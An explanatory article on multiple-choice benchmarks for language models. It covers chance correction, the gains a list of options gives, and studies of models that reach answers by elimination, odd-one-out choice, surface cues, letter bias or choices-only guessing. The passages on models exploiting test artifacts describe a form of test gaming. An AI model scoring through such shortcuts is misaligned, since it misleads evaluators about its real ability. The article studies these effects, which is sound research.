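# Selection Benchmarks for Language-Model Decisions: What Choosing from a Fixed List Measures

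## What is a selection benchmark, and what does its score measure?

A selection benchmark is a test that gives a language model a problem and a list of options from which it must choose one, as in a multiple-choice exam. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text and answer questions. The score is normally the share of problems on which the model picks the option marked correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take a high score as a sign that the model knows medicine or reasons well about law. But a doctor seeing a patient rarely has a short list of options known to include the correct one, so it matters how much of the model's score depends on being given the list.

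### The parts of an item

Each item has a question or situation, Q, and a candidate set of N options. One option, the key, counts as right, and the other N − 1 are distractors. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) say in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that distractors should sound plausible, because they are meant to catch misunderstandings. The model reads Q and all the options, picks one, and earns a point if it is the key.

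*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, includes a simple exam question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The key is 76, and 75 is a distractor for anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends.

An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, also chooses from a fixed list, but its options are the tools it has for the job. If a user writes "move my Thursday dentist appointment to Friday", the agent might have a calendar editor, an email search, a web browser and a calculator, and the correct choice is the calendar editor. Some systems only choose from a list. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) studies one such decision model, which returns a probability for each option without writing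 text, and includes a tool-choice dataset among its tests.

The third example, also from MMLU, is a diagnosis. Surgeons remove a man's thyroid and tie off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck, and afterwards his blood calcium is low. The test-taker must choose which damaged vessel explains this from four options: a branch of the costocervical trunk, a branch of the external carotid artery, a branch of the thyrocervical trunk (the key) and a tributary of the internal jugular vein. A surgeon without the list might name the inferior thyroid artery, or say that the parathyroid glands had lost their blood supply. Neither reply is wrong, though they don't match the key word for word. With the list, a reader can see what kind of answer is expected.

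Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question has a set of correct answers, which may be very large if paraphrases count. In free response, where the model answers without seeing any options, the grader has to decide whether the reply belongs to that set. With a candidate set, the grader only has to check whether the model picked the key. This makes grading easier, but it also puts the right answer in the model's input.

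A selection benchmark works only if none of its distractors is also a correct answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests whether models can recognise words separately from whether they can produce them. It sets each target word beside a word with similar spelling, a word with an overlapping definition and a random word of similar length and frequency. It still discarded 25 candidate sets after a judge accepted one of the distractors as an answer.

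### Producing, checking and selecting

People often conflate three tasks when they talk about what a model "can answer". In producing, the model is given only the question Q and must write an answer. In checking, it is given Q and one proposed answer, and replies yes or no. In selecting, it is given Q and several options, is told that one of them is right, and picks one.

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of these tasks by asking whether a perfect solver of one could also do another. By this test, selecting is strictly easier than checking. A perfect checker could select by checking each option and taking the one it accepts, but a perfect selector might be unable to check a single answer. It relies on the guarantee that one of its options is right, and a single answer comes with no such guarantee.

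An imperfect model benefits from the same guarantee. Suppose that, on the counting question, a model gives 76 a 40% chance of being right, 75 a 30% chance, and the other two options 15% each. If it judges each option separately and says yes only above 50%, it rejects all four, including the key, 76. If it has to select one option, it picks 76 and gets full marks, because selection only requires it to rank the key first, whatever probability it gives the key.

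Producing an answer can be harder or easier than checking one. If a question has one correct answer, someone who can always produce it can check any proposal by comparing the two, but someone who can only check may have to try exponentially many possible answers to find it. If a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking. Chandak and colleagues give the example of naming two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. This is easy to do by giving them different numbers of lines, but establishing that two arbitrary graphs differ can be very hard. Selecting can therefore also be harder than producing. For example, finding the only pair that differs in structure in a list of four graph pairs could be harder than naming such a pair yourself.

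The list helps a lot on ordinary exam questions, which mostly have one answer. Chandak and colleagues tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks, using the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. It scored about 52% when producing answers and about 50% when checking them, which required accepting the key and rejecting every distractor. Its selection score was well above both. On medical cases, *DiagnosisArena* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 31.09% when producing the diagnosis and 61.90% when picking it from a list, and attributes the difference to the options narrowing the problem.

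The argument from perfect solvers does not imply that every model scores higher when given a list of options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) found that small models often did worse with options than without, because difficult distractors drew them away from the correct answer.

### Why the format spread

Balepur and colleagues trace the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which he designed to measure pupils' reading comprehension efficiently. The US Army used the format on a large scale in its 1917 intelligence tests, and automatic scoring machines later removed most of the labour. Chandak and colleagues recount that Kelly came to have doubts and warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts.

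Researchers on machine reading wanted multiple choice for much the same reasons as schools did. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, paid crowd workers to write 660 short children's stories, each with four questions and four options per question. They chose this format because a program can grade it objectively, whereas a person has to grade an essay, and because it avoids arguments over which wording or sentence counts as the answer. To limit giveaways in the larger batch of 500 stories, they required that if the words of the correct answer appeared in the story, the words of at least two wrong answers did too. Even so, a simple program that matched words and measured the distance between them got about 58% on that batch, where blind guessing gets 25%. *NewsQA* (2016), a later reading test without options, calls the candidate set "a crutch" and says that the models that had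 done well on MCTest all relied on it.

MMLU made the format standard for testing general knowledge. Students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing free generation but rejected it because it is so hard to grade. Using human exams also let them compare models with people. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 95th percentile score for real candidates on the medical licensing exam at around 87%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, got 43.9%.

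Even when grading is automatic, a test's users must decide how to word the prompt and how to read the model's choice from its output. Hugging Face hosts a public ranking of openly available models, and its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how different implementations of MMLU gave widely different scores and even changed the order of the models.

Balepur and colleagues report that selection tasks made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. But they estimate that users asked the model to evaluate or compare something it had been given in only 7.2% of the queries in a public ChatGPT collection.

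### Correcting for chance

A model that picks at random from N options is right 1/N of the time on average. Raw accuracy means little without this chance level. *FactoryBench* (2026) points out that a score of 0.5 is evidence of ability when chance is one quarter, but not when it is one half.

The usual remedy is the chance-corrected score. Suppose a model knows the key on a fraction k of the items and guesses uniformly over all N options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

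A = k + (1 − k)/N,

and solving for k gives

k = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

Random guessing now scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. For GPT-3 on MMLU, with A = 0.439 and N = 4, the result is 0.189/0.75, or about 0.25. On this reading, GPT-3 could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing, and about 19 points of its 43.9% accuracy came from lucky guesses on the rest.

Schools have long used the same correction in another form. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 2025), a teaching module first printed in 1988, divides the number of wrong answers by N − 1 and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. A pupil with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test gets 25 − 12/4 = 22. If the pupil answers every question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the formula above. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic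 reasoning, scores language models the same way, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting 1/(N − 1) for each wrong one.

The number of options, N, can vary within a test, and this can change a ranking. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nominally has ten options per question, but in a Hugging Face forum post, *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic found that only 83% of the questions had ten. The rest had between three and nine, so a chance level of 10% is too low for them. *MuseBench* (2026) avoids this problem by correcting each item using its own N before averaging.

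The treatment of scores below chance can also change which model ranks higher. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* compares two hypothetical models on a free-response test and a test with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the first and 52 on the second, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Hugging Face treats 52 and 40 as both roughly chance, which puts B ahead because of its 10 on the free-response test. But the formula that corrects for chance turns 40 into −20, and if negative scores are kept, as they are in *FactoryBench*, A leads by 2 to −5.

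The larger problem is the assumption that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses uniformly over all N options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the equivalent assumption about human examinees "usually totally implausible". A test-taker who can rule out even one wrong option beats 1/N without knowing the answer, and one who firmly believes a wrong option does worse than a guesser. Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer because the result does not estimate what anyone would have scored if guessing had been impossible.

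The correction also cannot distinguish a model that solved the problems from one that made good use of the options. When N is fixed and the models answer every question, the correction only rescales and shifts raw accuracy, so two models with the same raw accuracy get the same corrected score.

### From choosing to deciding

Frary illustrates the remaining gap with a spelling test. A teacher dictates 100 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A pupil who spells 85 correctly can probably spell about 850 of the whole list. If the same test is multiple choice, scores rise, partly because pupils guess and partly because they recognise spellings they could not have written down. Frary writes that no theory predicts the size of the second effect, so someone has to measure it.

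Researchers have begun to compare how language models score with and without a list of options. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% on medical questions when they chose a diagnosis from options and 57.0% when they had to supply one. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models fell further on medical exam questions, from 82.3% to 50.9%. Yet *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about patients' hospital records, found a correlation of 0.948 between the two kinds of score across 23 models on questions about the records' content. A score from choosing among options may therefore overstate how often a model would be right without them, but still be a fairly good guide to which of two models is better. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model's unaided diagnosis needs to know how often the model is right without options. When does a score earned by choosing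 from a list support a claim about deciding without one?

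## How can a model find the right option without solving the problem?

In the lay summary of their paper, Raman and colleagues say that a model can work backwards from the options, eliminate unlikely ones or pick up on patterns in the list. Each of these can serve as a shortcut to the correct answer that doesn't use the ability the test should measure. Shortcuts require different amounts of subject knowledge, from none to a fair amount, so it matters which one a model used.

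### Eliminating implausible options

*Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example prompt that asks for 7741 times 3149. The options are 5666515401, "house", 24376409 and "Banana". A model that cannot multiply can still discard the two words and have an even chance of guessing the right number. If it knows a little arithmetic, it can identify the answer from the last digit. The factors end in 1 and 9, so the product must end in 9, and 24376409 is the only option that does.

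It is easy to work out how much elimination adds to a score. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions. On each of the others it discards m distractors, never the key, and guesses uniformly among the N − m options that remain. It gets 1/(N − m) of those questions right, so its expected accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)/(N − m).

For a model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test, this gives:

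| Distractors discarded (m) | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

If the model discards all three distractors, it scores 100% while still knowing only 40% of the answers.

The chance-corrected score ought to equal k, and with m = 0 it does. But the correction assumes that a model gains 1/N on each question it doesn't know, and this model gains 1/(N − m). The corrected score is therefore too high by

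(1 − k) × m / ((N − m)(N − 1)),

which is about 0.07 for one discarded distractor and 0.20 for two. A grader who knew m could use 1/(N − m) as the chance level and recover k. In practice m varies from question to question, and nothing in the model's choice of a letter shows what it was.

So two quite different models can get the same score. A model that can answer 60% of the questions on its own and guesses blindly on the rest also reaches 0.70. Without the list, the first model would get 40% and this one 60%.

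Elimination also brings models' scores closer together, at least if the models are equally good at it. If two models can each eliminate two distractors, one that knows 90% of the answers has a corrected score of 0.93 and one that knows 40% has 0.60, so a 50-point gap shrinks to 33 points.

Blind guessing does not seem to explain why models do better when they choose from a list. Raman and colleagues raised each model's free-response score to include the lucky guesses it would have made on a multiple-choice test. Nearly every model still did better when it saw the options before reasoning. Elimination could explain the difference, but so could several other shortcuts.

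### Picking the odd one out

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave models the options without the question and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. One list was a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the engine was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.

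Picking the odd one out can lead a model to the wrong answer. In the thyroid question from MMLU, three of the options are branches of arteries, and the other, a tributary of a vein, is wrong.

Finding the right option without solving the problem works far better when the distractors resemble each other. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its original multiple-choice version set one true answer among several false ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions.

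The tree uses two tricks. The first discards any answer that implies another on the list, because if it were right the other would be right too, and only one can be. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana and the loss of innocence in children. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither can be the single right answer. The second trick keeps the odd one out, which here is the loss of innocence. The tree applies each trick, keeps the shorter of the two resulting lists and guesses from it.

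The 79.6% comes from Turner's hand labelling of 256 questions, where random guessing would get 22.4%. It assumes that both tricks are applied perfectly, and Turner has since said the figure may be slightly too high because of a labelling mistake. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks itself, still without seeing the questions, the tree scored 66.6%.

Lin and colleagues, who built TruthfulQA, responded in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They doubt that models had made much use of the odd-one-out trick, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. If the extra options had given the answer away, they argue, capable models should have scored higher on the old version.

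This argument is weaker than it looks, because blind guessing gets 50% with two options. By the formula above, a model that cut every long list down to two options would only match its score on the two-option version, so it could eliminate many options without doing better on the old test. Lin and colleagues still recommend the new version, since future models may exploit the old one.

### Reading surface cues

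The new version has a different weakness, which is that an answer's wording partly reveals whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured six features of each answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are and how varied they are. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to these features without including the questions. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy on answers it had not been fitted to, where chance is 50%.

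Most of the signal came from negation. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because "No" is often the truthful reply to a question that invites a popular misconception. A model that chooses such an answer may be answering honestly, but a model that simply prefers answers beginning with "No" gets credit for the same items.

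Length can be an even stronger cue. HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, which contain made-up information. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Given a random answer of each kind, the six-feature classifier ranks them correctly about 97% of the time. In another benchmark, HaluBench, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA with their labels unchanged. Namjoo and colleagues found that the classifier did just as well on those.

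A model can also recognize the right option because it is more precise than the others. In one item studied by Balepur and colleagues, a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. Test-writers may leave this kind of clue when they calculate the right answer and then make up round numbers for the wrong options.

These results show that the cues exist, but not that models use them. The classifier learned from labelled answers which way each cue points, and the direction differs between benchmarks. True answers tend to be slightly longer than false ones in TruthfulQA but much shorter in HaluEval QA. A model without labelled examples would have to guess the direction or have learned it in training. Models are more likely to use the cues when developers train them on part of a benchmark and test them on the rest, because they can learn the cues from the training part.

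### Guessing the hidden question

A model can often guess the question from the options alone. In experiments by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, one model wrote that it was "confident the question is asking about the best way to ensure reliable results". If one of the options were "repeat the experiment several times", a model that had guessed this question could choose that option using what it knows about experiments.

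This takes more skill than spotting a long answer, and it may take more than answering the original question, but it still depends on the list. A milder form occurs when the question is visible but ambiguous, as in the thyroid case, where the options show that the examiner wants a vessel.

### Testing each option in the problem

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. *STEER-ME*, the benchmark of economic reasoning, includes questions that ask how much labour a firm should use to maximise its profit. The intended method is to take the derivative of the profit function and find where it equals zero. *STEER-ME* reports that models often substituted each option into the profit function instead and picked the one that gave the highest profit.

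A firm that earns a profit of 40√L − 4L from L units of labour maximises it at L = 25, where the derivative, 20/√L − 4, is zero. If the options are 9, 16, 25 and 36, a model can skip the calculus and work out the profit for each. The profits are 84, 96, 100 and 96, so it picks 25.

The model has to understand the profit function and calculate correctly, and both are economic skills. But it has compared only four amounts of labour, while the question was about every possible amount. A manager without a list would have to decide which amounts to try. If the problem asked for the maximum profit instead, the options would be sums of money, and the model could not substitute them for L.

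### Taking the nearest option

A model can also make a small mistake and use the list to correct it. If it multiplies 7741 by 3149 and gets 24376509, it won't find that number among the options, but it may choose 24376409 because only one digit is different. It then gets full marks, although it would have entered the wrong number in a spreadsheet, where it has no options to compare with.

Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a reasoning model, one trained to write out its thinking before it answers, got right with options and wrong without them. The model had picked the option closest to its own free-response answer in only about 23% of these cases, so this strategy can't explain most of the improvement.

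### Favouring a letter or position

Many models choose certain option letters more often than others, regardless of the options' content. Zhu and colleagues tested models on the same kind of arithmetic questions with the correct answer placed either at random or always at A. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, scored 65.0% with random placement and 85.4% when the answer was always A. Qwen2.5-14B, from Alibaba, went from 74.2% to 92.9%.

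A preference for one letter raises a model's score only where the correct answers follow a pattern. If they are spread evenly over N letters, a model that always answers A when it doesn't know is right 1/N of the time, the same as a random guesser. It loses marks if the preference overrides something it does know.

The pattern can come from the solved examples that testers often put before each question to show the model what to do. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA from random words, with four options per question and one marked correct at random. The questions can't be solved, so accuracy should be about 25%. But when the models were given five examples, and the correct option was in the same position in the examples and the test questions, some scored above 95%. The reasoning of some of these models explicitly referred to the answers in the examples.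 No model averaged below 40%.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the full text of the option they chose. Several models dropped to nearly 25%, though some stayed around 50%. Few real benchmarks put every correct answer in the same position, so this result is better evidence of what models can pick up than of how much it inflates published scores.

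### Seeing the options together

A model can compare options only if it sees them together, and for years many tests didn't present them that way. The testing program gave the model the question without the list of options, measured how probable the model considered each option as a continuation, and took the most probable one. Lin and colleagues originally scored TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version this way. The odd-one-out trick became a concern when others began to show models all the options at once.

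*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared the two methods on ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions with an Easy set and a Challenge set. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge set when it considered each option separately and 93% when it saw them all together. Scores on the Easy set rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank, by as much as a factor of six for some models.

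The change in method also made progress look faster than it was. Meta's published score on the Challenge set rose from 57.4% for Llama 2 70B to 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, and Borchmann concluded that Meta had switched methods between the two. In Borchmann's runs, Llama 3 scored about 7 points higher than Llama 2 with the options presented separately and about 12 points higher with the full list shown, so most of the 35-point rise came from the switch.

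Borchmann considers showing the full list the fairer test, because some questions make no sense without it. One asks which thing most likely has the greatest mass, and a puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions and found that 31% of the Challenge set and 21% of the Easy set needed this kind of comparison.

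That is a good reason to show the list, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Llama 3.1 improved by 29 points on the Challenge set. If all of this had come from the 31% of questions that need comparison, the model would have got almost none of them right without the options, which is worse than guessing. So some of the gain must have come from questions that make sense without a list, where the options may have helped through elimination or another shortcut. Borchmann accepts that showing the options may make patterns easier to exploit, but thinks the benefits outweigh this.

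### Asking models to eliminate

Researchers have also tried to improve models' answers by having them deliberately eliminate options first. In *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023), the model scores all the options, a program blanks out those with below-average scores, and the model then chooses from the rest. With FLAN-T5-XL, a small model by today's standards, this method beat ordinary multiple-choice prompting on five of eight reasoning tasks and came close on the other three.

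In a follow-up on eight further tasks, the method raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points on the four logical tasks and lowered it by 2 to 6 points on the four that relied on commonsense or social knowledge.

Ma and Du also found that when the program removed only the lowest-scoring option, the key survived this first step 91.9% of the time, but the model then chose it only 68.7% of the time. Removing one option at random from a list of five would keep the key 80% of the time. The model was therefore fairly good at recognising a bad option even when it couldn't find the right one, which is the assumption behind the elimination formula.

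Models from around 2023 were much worse at naming the wrong option than the right one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, cut questions down to two options and asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models for either the right option or the wrong one. With two options, these tasks are logically the same. Every model did worse on every dataset when asked for the wrong option, and the smaller models often did worse than chance. The gap was narrower for larger models. On longer lists, LLaMA-2's accuracy fell with each additional option it had to eliminate.

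Newer experiments by Zhu and colleagues show the same split. They dropped the options to which a model gave below-average probability, relabelled the rest and asked again, after correcting for the model's preference for certain letters. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro. But when they had Gemma-3-12B identify the incorrect options and then removed them, its accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell from 64.4% to 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models are bad at identifying incorrect options because they are trained mostly on correct answers.

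The gains are a little surprising because the model's first choice always stays on the list, so accuracy can change only if the model chooses a different option after the weak ones are removed. This is a case of option-set dependence, in which other options on the list change a model's relative preference between two options.

All these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, so they don't show that today's models are bad at elimination. The reasoning models that Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied in 2025 eliminated options without being told to.

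### Elimination with relevant knowledge and without it

One of those models rejected some options, writing that "Spiders eat insects, not grass, and rabbits eat plants, not mice". A biology test should reward that knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compare this to students making informed guesses from partial knowledge, and they object to treating every success of this kind as a flaw in the test. By contrast, a model needs no knowledge of the song to discard "weed" because "marijuana" is also on the list.

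The elimination formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because it uses only the number of distractors the model discards. An editor can tell them apart by rewriting the list. The first trick stops working if the editor replaces the paraphrases in the song question with unrelated false answers. But a model that knows what rabbits eat can still reject the food chain with the mice, even when all the chains have the same length and style.

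Elimination based on real knowledge can still make a model look more capable than it would be without a list. Knowing that rabbits don't eat mice is enough to reject a bad food chain, but not to draw up a good one. Elimination is useful outside exams too, since doctors reach some diagnoses by exclusion and engineers find faults by ruling out causes. But they first have to think of the possibilities themselves, whereas on a selection benchmark the test-writer supplies them.

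## How well do models score when the question is hidden?

A model can use several of these shortcuts with only the list of options. To measure how much the list gives away, researchers hide the question and count how often a model still picks the key. In this choices-only test, the model sees the options with their usual letters and an instruction to select the correct one. If nothing in the options hinted at the key, the model would score at chance, which is 25% with four options. Models usually score well above that, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the benchmarks.

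### From hidden premises to hidden questions

An earlier version of this test comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. "Nobody is making music", for example, contradicts "A man is playing the guitar on stage". The correct answer depends on both sentences, but in 2018 several researchers trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and these beat chance on examples they hadn't seen, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) recount in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A classifier could, for instance, learn to answer "contradicts" whenever it saw a word like "nobody" if the people who wrote the contradictions often used such words.

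Those classifiers had to be trained for the purpose. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that large language models can do something similar after seeing 5 to 25 solved examples. They tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on MMLU, ARC's Challenge set, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it reached 58.5%. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag had correct answers written by people and distractors written by a model, so a difference in style may have given the answers away.

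Without such a baseline, a preference for one letter can be mistaken for knowledge. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the choices-only test on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, a little above chance, but it answered A on 92% of the questions.

### How much the options give away

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, ran 17 open models on six English and Chinese benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse a prompt that contains no question. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the passages and 89.2% with them. With the questions hidden, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the six benchmarks.

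With the questions hidden, almost every model kept more than half of its normal score on MMLU. Guessing accounts for part of this, since a model that normally scores 50% would keep half of its score by chance. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% without the questions and about 82.7% with them. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.32 and 0.77, so it kept about two fifths of its corrected score.

Prompting a model shows only the information that model uses. To measure how much information the options contain, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the answer marked correct from the options alone, then tested it on options it hadn't seen.

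| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, so the classifier had neither the question nor the picture. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to be free of giveaways. Models that are only prompted score lower on it than on the full HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

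These figures describe the benchmarks more than any model's behaviour. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on which options were correct in other questions from the same benchmark, but only 23% without that training, so the training added 18 points. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use patterns in the options when it can see the question.

Stronger models can find a lot of information in the options without special training. On the Ukrainian exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with the questions hidden. Ovcharov showed it each list of options in eight different orders, and on 11.8% of the questions, about 1,400, it chose the correct answer every time. Random guessing would be expected to do that on fewer than one question. Ovcharov then removed the questions that this model could answer from the options alone and gave GPT-5.6 the options for the remaining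 8,128. It still scored 51.5%. Filtering a benchmark with one model may therefore leave many clues that another model can use.

### Reasoning models without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested whether models that reason before answering are even better at answering without the question. They ran 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. Each model took the test with and without the questions, and with and without written reasoning. They gave the models no solved examples this time, but told them to use "any strategy necessary".

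Every model scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. On ARC without the questions, GPT-5 Mini rose from 46.4% to 52.9% with reasoning, while Cohere's Command R fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. When the researchers had three of the models reason for longer, their scores without the questions barely changed.

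This is mildly reassuring about ordinary scores. If reasoning mainly helped models find clues in the answer options, it should have helped about as often with the question hidden. But reasoning could also help with shortcuts that need both the question and the options, such as trying each option in a formula. Hiding the question blocks those shortcuts too, so this comparison can't rule them out.

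Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same on SuperGPQA whether or not they could see the questions, so they may have got most of their points from the lists of answer options. With reasoning, the gap between their scores with and without the questions grew noticeably.

A person who couldn't see the question might decline to answer, so the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. With reasoning, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, while a few other models' scores rose slightly. All the scores stayed far above chance. With a more conventional prompt that didn't encourage models to use whatever strategy they could, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored about four points lower, mostly because they abstained more often.

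### Could the models be remembering the answers?

Benchmarks circulate online, and a model trained on one might be able to identify the correct answer from the options alone. Findings differ on how much this matters.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave models the question but removed the differences between the options. One prompt repeated the correct answer under A, B, C and D, and another left all four options blank. A model could do well only if it remembered the correct answer's letter. The models beat the majority baseline only once, by a small margin, so the researchers found no evidence that memory alone explained the choices-only scores.

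Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, suspecting that models had memorised the original combinations of options. Shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy on ARC without the questions, which went from 38.37% to 38.19%. They then kept each correct answer but replaced the wrong options with ones from other questions. In their example, the hidden question asks for the capital of Japan. A model picks Tokyo when the wrong options are London, Washington and Beijing, but picks Sydney when they are changed to Paris, Sydney and Seoul. On MMLU, this replacement cut Qwen2-72B's score from 48.8% to 35.3%.

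Training LLaMA-2-7B on the questions from 15 MMLU subjects raised its accuracy on those subjects from 30.8% to 63.1% when it saw only the answer choices. On 15 other subjects, its choices-only accuracy rose only from 27.7% to 36.5%.

So training on a benchmark can produce very high scores even when the questions are hidden, but this doesn't show that the released models score well for that reason. Swapping the distractors would also lower the score of a model that picked the odd one out or guessed the question from what the original four options had in common. The nine-point rise on subjects the model hadn't trained on can't come from remembered answers.

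The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The prompts in *Artifacts or Abduction* can detect a model that has memorised answer letters, but not one that has memorised the text of an answer. The shuffling experiment suggests that letters weren't what mattered. Neither test would detect a model that had memorised "Tokyo" as the answer when the other options are London, Washington and Beijing.

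### Do they work out the question?

The other leading explanation is that models guess what the question was. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested this by having the model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the choices-only test. When they replaced the model's question with a random one from the same benchmark, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 pairings, so the models' own questions helped somewhat.

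The researchers then read the questions that LLaMA-2 had written for ARC. Of the 43 answerable questions that had led the model to the correct answer, 42% meant the same as the original question. None of the answerable questions that had led it to a wrong answer did.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found a much higher rate of matching guesses in their newer models. When a model guessed at the hidden ARC question in its reasoning, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if the model chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the rates were 77% and 13%. None of the guesses reproduced the original wording, but the models may still have seen the questions before.

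These percentages leave out cases in which the model wrote no question. On four medical benchmarks, *From Small to Large* asked twelve current models to reconstruct every hidden question from its four options, and the strongest succeeded about 25% of the time. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the normal test. This may be partly because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

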